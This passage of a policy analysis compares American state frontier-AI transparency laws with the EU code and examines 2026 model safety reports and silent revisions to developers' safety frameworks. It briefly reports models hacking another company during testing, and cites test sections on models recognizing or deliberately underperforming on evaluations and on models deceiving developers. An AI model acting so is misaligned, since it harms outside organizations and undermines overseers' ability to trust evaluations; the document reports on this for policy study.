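| Deadline | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment | By release, but the full report may come up to 15 business days later |
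| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | AI Office can have the model tested |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois act as adding to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonized and "a de facto national compliance standard". For transparency reports, the statutes support the second view, because one system card, published by deployment day with its summaries in machine-readable form, would satisfy all three states. The laws differ more on other duties, such as audits, registration and incident reports. Incident reports are due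 within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

The same system card would satisfy the AI Office only if it also contained the fuller evidence that a Model Report needs. A developer could meet all four sets of rules with one document by publishing its entire Model Report, adding the few items that only the states require, and giving the AI Office the link. But few developers would want to give up the confidentiality that the EU code offers.

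A more practical solution is to write one master document, send all of it to the AI Office, and publish a shorter version that meets the states' rules. Because the states have no equivalent of the EU's grace period, American readers could have the shorter version up to three weeks before European officials have the evidence behind it.

The shared document would also need to cover two different definitions of risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, warns that small differences in definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles to legislation. A state could address this by accepting compliance with the EU rules. SB 315 has no such clause, but another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have done this for developers that produced a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements.

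### Flexibility and verification

The case for leaving so much to developers is that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may make bad rules permanent if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, which legislators can then use to write better laws.

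The pace of AI progress supports this argument. If California had written the eight-hour threshold from METR's example framework into law, the legislature would probably have had to amend it already. This is a good reason to keep tests out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no common tests, because an agency could choose the tests and replace them as models improve.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have a power of this kind. In a November 2025 critique, it called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. It objected that the law sets no minimum for companies' commitments and has no systematic way to verify that they are kept, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk, or drop a promise by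 publishing a new policy and justifying the change.

A company that does little or nothing about safety is more likely to hide this behind a few general paragraphs than to admit it, although the admission would be more informative. Verification helps only partly, since an auditor can't check a claim that is too vague to be wrong. Minimum standards for content would address the vagueness more directly.

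Both groups cite the 2025 California report on frontier AI policy. Ziosi and her co-authors trace the "trust but verify" approach to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. They disagree about whether SB 53 includes enough verification, and the critics have the stronger case. The act protects whistleblowers and penalizes false statements, but it doesn't require audits or give any agency the power to test a model.

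The Carnegie writers partly concede this. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as something California has yet to decide. Some of them have a stake in the approach. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the 2025 report, and Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries.

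### OpenAI's proposed amendments

SB 53's limits became clearer when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident didn't trigger any duty under the law, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). No transparency report was due because the models were still in testing. The separate rules on incident reports mostly apply after someone has been killed or hurt, or after a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm. They also cover a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company doesn't fit any of these descriptions well.

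On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning behaviour that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

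OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs while young companies often could not. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, now similarly argues that the expensive monitoring in OpenAI's own proposal could protect it from smaller rivals, but adds that the safeguards may be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The concern about rivals is stronger if the new duties reach start-ups than if they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

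The amendments would extend the law to the period before release, when officials have the most time to act. But they would do little to improve the transparency reports, because a developer could monitor every training run closely and still publish a summary with no figures.

### Whether the state laws will last

Federal law could displace all of these rules. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these challenges would have to succeed in court. Congress could go further and pass a law that overrides the state laws (preemption). SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts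 it.

Congress has several such proposals. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During that period, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have a federal duty to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

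A federal reporting requirement could make reports more comparable if one agency set the format and the tests. But it could also give readers less information if the federal rules were vague and states could no longer add to them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considers it harmful overall as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

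In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

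OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that could later become a national standard, according to *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). If Congress copied the states' common text, the word "summary" would remain undefined.

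## What developers published in the first year of California's law

SB 53 requires a "summary" of risk assessments but does not define the term. The reports that developers published in 2026 are the best guide to how they interpret it, and their interpretations vary widely. Anthropic's system cards run to hundreds of pages and include findings that embarrass the company. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that the document's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities so as to show where it would be most useful.

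### Five reports from 2026

Anthropic offers its strongest model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 covers every item on California's list, though some only briefly. On languages, for example, the introduction states only that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies.

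OpenAI (2026) published its card for GPT-6 Astra as a web page and has amended it since. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the capability levels in Google's own framework. The report also has a section on whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them.

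Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the company's decision to launch Muse Spark. In its card for Grok 4.6, xAI describes the model's intended uses and states that it is not meant to make high-stakes medical, legal or financial decisions without human oversight.

The table gives examples from each report, not a full inventory.

| Developer and model | Dates in 2026 | SB 53 items covered include | Tests, results and outside evaluators include |
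|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Model and card: 1 September | All | Virology tasks: 0.81 and 0.87; virology questions: 0.58; outside testing by METR |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Model and card: 3 September; card amended 22 and 29 September | Result of the cybersecurity assessment; safeguards | "Critical" cybersecurity level |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Limited release: 30 September; report: October | Risk assessments; safeguards; outside evaluators' role | Assessments against capability levels; independent tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk |
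| Meta: Muse Spark | Report format announced: 8 April | Risk assessments; steps taken under its framework | Assessments of chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control |
| xAI: Grok 4.6 | On Google Cloud: 21 August | Intended uses; restrictions | Results for the final deployed version |

When SB 53 required Google to publish a report on Gemini 4 Argon depends on the meaning of "deploy". In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was giving Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained the company's safety approach 13 days later in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. If the partners were only testing the model, SB 53 did not yet require a report. Using it to defend their own systems would look more like deployment.

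Meta's choice of which risks to assess may reflect which rules it follows. The three risks in its preparedness assessment roughly match those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They don't include harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires signatories to assess. Meta refused to sign that code. Anthropic signed it and tested for manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people.

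Length is a poor guide to how much a report reveals about severe risks. The Fable 5.1 card has about 210 pages, but the chapters on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity take up only 45. Another 40 cover general capabilities such as coding and office work, and 27 cover the model's welfare, a topic SB 53 does not require developers to address.

These reports also went out of date quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented the successors to Muse Spark on 12 October. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) announced a stronger Google model on 28 October, about two weeks after the safety post for Argon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November.

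### Two successive cards from Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, 12 weeks before the card for version 5.1. Much of the introduction is the same in both. Anthropic added one word, "as", to the 65-word paragraph on crowd workers. In the section on training, it changed "substantial" post-training to "rigorous", but readers can't tell from this whether the training itself changed. The only useful addition to that section is the model's knowledge cutoff, June 2026.

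Regular readers have learned to skip such passages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card at length, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the 319-page June card followed "very similar documents" for three earlier models, so he would pass over what had barely changed. This works for someone who has read the earlier cards, but a newcomer has to work out which pages are new.

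Other repeated passages are useful. Anthropic defines its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons the same way in both cards. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. The September card also repeats three automated tests of virology skills from the June card, so readers can compare the two models.

The most important change is in Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic judged this risk to be "very low" in June and "low" in September. It explained that recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

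A reader comparing the texts could easily have missed this change. The June card's executive summary originally gave the risk as "low" by mistake, and Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June. Anyone who had saved the original version would have seen "low" in both cards. However, Anthropic records its corrections in a changelog and states in the September card that the assessment has changed.

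Anthropic also relied on the earlier judgement when it assessed another model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the company said that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. If the assessment of Fable 5 is too optimistic, every later assessment that relies on it may be too.

Neither label has a number, so readers know the direction of the change but not its size. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi proposes judging a system card by whether an outsider can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. An outsider can follow most of the September card's argument on biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic therefore treats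 the model as able to help with known weapons, and lists protections such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. It then concludes that the remaining risk is "low, but still not negligible", though it gives no figure linking the protections to that conclusion.

The second biological threshold, for help with new weapons, is harder to check because it depends mainly on expert judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), writing about the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that scores keep rising without crossing the threshold and asked what score would have been high enough.

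Omissions from the later report are also informative. In June, Anthropic described a trial in which five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The September table of tests includes no such trial. Anthropic says it may skip expensive trials for models that don't advance the frontier, and it considers Mythos 5.1 only modestly more capable than Mythos 5 in this area. That may be a good reason, but a program that looked only for repeated text would not detect the omission.

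Anthropic repeated an exercise in which biologists worked with AI specialists to protect crops from an engineered disease. In June, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. In September, the teams with a plant-disease specialist did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. With only five or six teams, one strong team could reverse the result, so the difference is weak evidence that the newer model is less helpful.

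The September card is about a third shorter. Most of the cut came from the alignment chapter, which fell from 119 pages to 49 even as Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk. The company had published a separate risk report in August, so the shorter card doesn't necessarily mean it disclosed less, but readers now need both documents to follow the argument.

Google and Meta also rely on earlier documents. Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a smaller model, refers readers to the previous model's card for acceptable uses and for more on known limitations. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* builds on the first Muse Spark report and focuses on what changed, mainly that outside programmers could now connect the model to their own tools. Meta's approach is more helpful because readers learn why the new version needed more testing.

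### Why readers cannot rank the models

OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 100%. A section of Anthropic's card reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on the test than Opus 5.

But both companies may have followed different protocols for tests with the same name, and safeguards can also change the result. In June, Fable 5 routed cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so it scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without that safeguard, scored far higher, and both scores are correct.

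If two models both score 100% on a test, readers cannot use it to tell which model is more dangerous.

The virology questions show how little it takes to change a ranking. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions, many of them about images, on which human experts average 0.221. Anthropic updated the software for this test in 2026 so that it could control how long newer models think. It then published scores from both versions for two of its own models:

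| Version of the test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.59 | 0.56 | Opus 5, by 0.03 |
| Updated | 0.55 | 0.59 | Mythos 5, by 0.04 |

The order reversed between versions even though the company and the models were the same. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But if the models came from rival companies, one using the old version and the other the updated one, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would both score 0.59 and appear tied. Without knowing which version each company used, readers couldn't choose among the three possible rankings.

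Rival companies' tests are likely to differ in other ways besides the version. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier copy of Mythos 5.1 that it had trained to refuse less, because refusals would have hidden some of the model's knowledge. A competitor that tested its finished product could report a lower score for a model with the same knowledge, because that product would refuse some questions.

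If a company keeps a test to itself, readers cannot use it to compare that company's models with its rivals'. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, using the same internal set of requests as the Grok 4 card. This lets readers compare successive Grok models, but no other developer can run the test. Tests that outside organizations control are more promising. Anthropic's biology tests include a genetic design challenge from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that has given it to 57 people since 2018. If other developers used the same challenge under the same rules, readers could compare all their models with the same group of people.

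### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53, made by a watchdog against OpenAI, came about five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) described the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* on 10 February, the week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework.

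The framework required safeguards for models at that level, intended to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, the company may have violated both SB 53 and its own framework.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, writing that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

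Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the requirement was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

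That second objection is difficult to settle because OpenAI, by its own account, had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used other tests as proxies while it developed better ones. Its clarification therefore replaced a condition that outsiders could check, the "high" rating, with one that depends partly on OpenAI's judgement.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's reading of the framework was correct. The act's good-faith exemption for false statements does not clearly cover a failure to follow the framework.

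The dispute shows that specific commitments are valuable because outsiders can check them. OpenAI had published a risk level and the safeguards for it, then announced that a model had reached that level. An outside group could compare the documents within days, without a subpoena or access to the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the apparent violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

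Another number led to a similar disagreement in November. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and 5.1 rule out one kind of risk partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's research pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross this threshold either. Having a number made that decision much easier to dispute, and Mowshowitz did so by citing METR's recent estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

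But the Codex dispute could also lead a company's lawyers to write vaguer promises. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards for models with advanced cybersecurity capabilities", the Midas Project would have had no clear breach to report. To avoid a similar accusation, lawyers might add conditions to each promise or replace a required safeguard with a list of options, both of which would be legal.

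Seven months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, a more serious level than the one at issue in the dispute. Its overview defines "Critical" as meaning that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The dispute did not stop the company from reporting an alarming result, though it may have made its lawyers more careful about promising what will follow from one.

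### Two reviews of the wider industry

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

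The two areas closest to the subject of safety reports are risk assessment and information sharing:

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall | Previous overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D |
| xAI | D- | D | F | D |

Every company does at least as well on sharing information as on assessing risk, and the leading companies do better on sharing information. This suggests that better reporting rules alone would not fix the weaknesses in the leading companies' reports, because a company cannot publish results from tests it has not run. For example, the panel criticized xAI for having no data on whether its models can carry out AI research.

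The index also noted that the five companies in the table had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But by its assessment, these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release, so the extra length does not necessarily make them easier to enforce.

The changes in overall grades are weak evidence about SB 53. Meta rose and xAI fell, although the same law applies to both. The institute had also added two indicators on safety incidents and military use since the previous edition, so a company's grade could fall without its reports getting worse. Even the grade for information sharing includes matters unrelated to safety reports, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The reviewers chose their own weights.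 They considered evidence only up to 3 June, which excluded the reports on Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) to see how well 13 organizations document the effects of their models after release. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organizations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made only limited progress.

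Partnership on AI also warns in its review that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. The EU's Model Reports and California's summaries of internal use are examples. Officials may learn more as a result, but Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust that public information can. Because its review relies on public documents, the group cannot tell whether a company that publishes little is hiding something or has sent a full account to a regulator.

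The review also covers environmental effects. It found that companies report these differently, so it recommends common standards. It was not designed to assess pre-release tests, so it offers little evidence on whether transparency reports have improved.

### Before and after January 2026

The clearest failures of the voluntary system came in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Google said on 2 April that a safety report on the already released Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but it had published none a week later. In July, xAI released Grok 4 with no system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The card xAI eventually published is dated 20 August, at least 34 days after the release.

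In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their flagship reports on release day. This doesn't show that SB 53 made reporting faster, because the two companies that had been late were different ones. xAI had also produced a card for Grok 4.1 by 17 November 2025, six weeks before the law took effect. It may have been preparing for the law, which Newsom had signed in September, or responding to the criticism over Grok 4. Because companies can act before a deadline, the law may have influenced some reports published before 1 January.

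Developers had also published much of this content before the law took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 with a high level of detail and more than ten tests of biological and chemical risk, including the same three kinds of virology test that Anthropic used in September 2026. Google DeepMind had published a separate account of severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, in November 2025. xAI's sentence about reusing its refusal test is almost the same in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) as in its April 2026 card.

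Of the developers, Meta is the most likely to have changed its reporting because of the law. On 8 April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, it announced a new series of reports that would include test results, its reasons for releasing a model and where its tests fell short. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, so the code's detailed requirements are a less likely explanation than they would be for Google. But the AI Act still applies to Meta, and the company may also have wanted customers to trust the new line of models it was launching.

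A one-year comparison can show that required items now appear, how soon after a release they appear, and that the law has not yet produced comparable tests. It cannot separate the law's influence from that of the EU rules, public criticism or the models themselves. For example, OpenAI could not have reported a "Critical" cybersecurity rating in 2025, because none of its models had reached that level.

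Researchers could learn more by comparing sections within a report. If the sections that SB 53 requires became more specific while voluntary ones, such as Anthropic's chapter on model welfare, stayed the same, the law would be a likelier cause. Researchers could also compare reports on models just above and just below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Either method would need several years of reports. Carry-over takes time to measure because a company writing its first report under a new law has no earlier one to copy from.

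## How developers account for changes to their safety frameworks

Companies have published and revised safety frameworks since 2023, so researchers can already compare successive versions. These revisions affect how to read a transparency report, because a company can change a limit and then pass a test it would previously have failed.

### A reason for the change, but no list

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification", which the act does not define, has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to list what changed or keep the old version online.

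The EU code is slightly more demanding. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a changelog "describing how and why" the framework has changed, with a version number and date. Signatories must give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of approving it. The public may see only a summarized version or nothing.

The hypothetical developer of Model K shows how little these rules can require. Its limit for release without extra safeguards was 15 percentage points, and Model L exceeded it with a gap of 18. Suppose the developer now raises the limit to 20 and explains that it has "updated its biological thresholds to reflect current threat models". That explanation is a justification, and arguably also a changelog covering how and why the framework changed. But readers would not learn that the limit had gone up, or that Model L had exceeded the old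 one.

### Tracing 710 commitments

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks that could still be found, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the developers had released more than one version, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions.

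Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones, with help from a Claude language model. A commitment is a statement in which a company undertakes to do something, however weakly. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, though it would barely affect a carry-over score.

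For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of it. The change is announced if the explanation identifies it and its direction, even as part of a group of changes. It is partly announced if the explanation names the subject but not what happened to it, and silent if the explanation doesn't identify it at all. Four examples show the difference:

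| Change to the framework | Company's explanation | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Meta may now release a "high" risk model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough | Changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft discusses improvements to its framework every 12 months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
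| Google DeepMind's threshold for speeding up AI research no longer mentions a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate | Definitions "sharpened" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI no longer promises to keep enabling external research and government access | Not in any of the 12 changelog items | Silent |

Microsoft's change also suggests that a legal minimum can weaken a voluntary practice. Microsoft cited regulation when it moved from reviews every six months to reviews every 12 months, and both SB 53 and the EU code call for a yearly review.

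Eight of the 12 revisions came with an explanation. They contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. Zhu calculates two rates from these figures. The strict rate counts a partly announced change as silent:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 ≈ 64%

The lenient rate counts only the changes that the explanation missed completely:

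lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

### Mostly weaker, and less often announced

The headline rates leave out xAI, which gave no explanation for any of its four revisions. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71%. In one of those revisions, made in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced a numerical limit (a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK) with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published explanation for the revision and does not discuss whether xAI broke the law, but a revision with 44 material changes would seem to need a justification.

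Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu coded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another; without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. The frameworks also added 173 new commitments, which the 75% figure excludes. If they are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes.

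Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear how it had changed. Google DeepMind's "sharpened" definitions are an example. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%.

This result is less certain than the overall rate. Zhu's test of the difference treats each change as independent, although one person may have written the explanation for dozens of them. The same pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, but OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings, and three others contained only four each. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in the new measures they have worked on.

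Longer explanations were not much better. Anthropic's account of its largest revision was more than 14,000 words long, but 67% of the changes still counted as silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate, 48%, in an account of 358 words. Zhu suggests that listing more separate items helps, but the evidence is weak. Microsoft and OpenAI both listed one item for every three and a half changes, yet Microsoft's strict rate was 86% and OpenAI's was 57%. An item such as "adjusting the update cadence" adds to the count but does not specify whether reviews will become more or less frequent.

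### How far to trust the rates

Zhu was the only human coder. Claude language models, which are made by one of the companies in the study, did the first pass and the independent checks. The checks measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, at 0.94 and 1.00. On whether the company had announced a change, they reached only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions.

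Most of these disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Zhu's own codes also changed after the disputed cases were re-examined, which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more stable, at least when the same person and related models apply the same rules.

Both rates also depend on how finely a researcher divides the text. Suppose a company makes four changes to one section of its framework and announces only one. If the researcher counts each change separately, 75% are silent. If the researcher treats the whole section as announced because one change was, none are silent. When Zhu grouped changes by section in this way, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

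Human readers tend to describe changes at a broader level still. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe six main changes in a revision where Zhu counted 86. Their summary is more useful to someone who wants to know where the company is heading, while Zhu's count better suits an auditor, who has to know exactly which promises still apply.

The study offers little evidence on whether SB 53 changed anything. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, so silence about changes did not become less common. But the two groups involve different companies. The later one includes Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover, and more than a third of its changes come from a single Anthropic policy that Anthropic considers voluntary.

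### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. On 19 December 2025, it added a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic uses the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps the older policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

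Zhu found that the compliance framework's section on updates follows SB 53 almost word for word, including the 30-day deadline for a justification. It also promises a changelog, which SB 53 does not require.

A separate legal document has some advantages. Officials know which promises the company accepts as binding, and one text can serve both California and the EU. The company can also set ambitious goals elsewhere without risking a penalty for missing them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, introduced a public roadmap of safety goals that the company explicitly does not treat as hard commitments.

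The drawback is that the law may not cover the most specific promises. If a court accepted Anthropic's division, the attorney general could seek a penalty when a company broke a promise in its compliance framework, but not when it broke one that appears only in its voluntary policy. Companies would then have a reason to keep the binding document general.

But a court might not accept the division. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, a definition that also fits the Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them.

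Readers also have to follow both the voluntary policy and the compliance framework. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Someone who read only that policy might conclude that Anthropic had stopped assessing these risks, but the compliance framework covers them.

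Moving a commitment to another document can also make it vaguer. The older policy described planned security audits in some detail, including checks on a sample of controls and tests by well-known outside experts. The nearest equivalent in the compliance framework says security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". According to Zhu, Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 did not connect the two.

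When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Two months later, it revised its own commitments, openly dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and explained its reasons at length. But Zhu found that the explanation entirely omitted 27 of the revision's 86 material changes.

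A developer can weaken a promise without weakening its protections. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not follow. They also value the new risk reports that version 3.0 requires, but note that these still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

The compliance framework is harder to check. Its changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the hosting website by the time Zhu collected the documents. According to the March 2026 entry, the company revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the old text, readers cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

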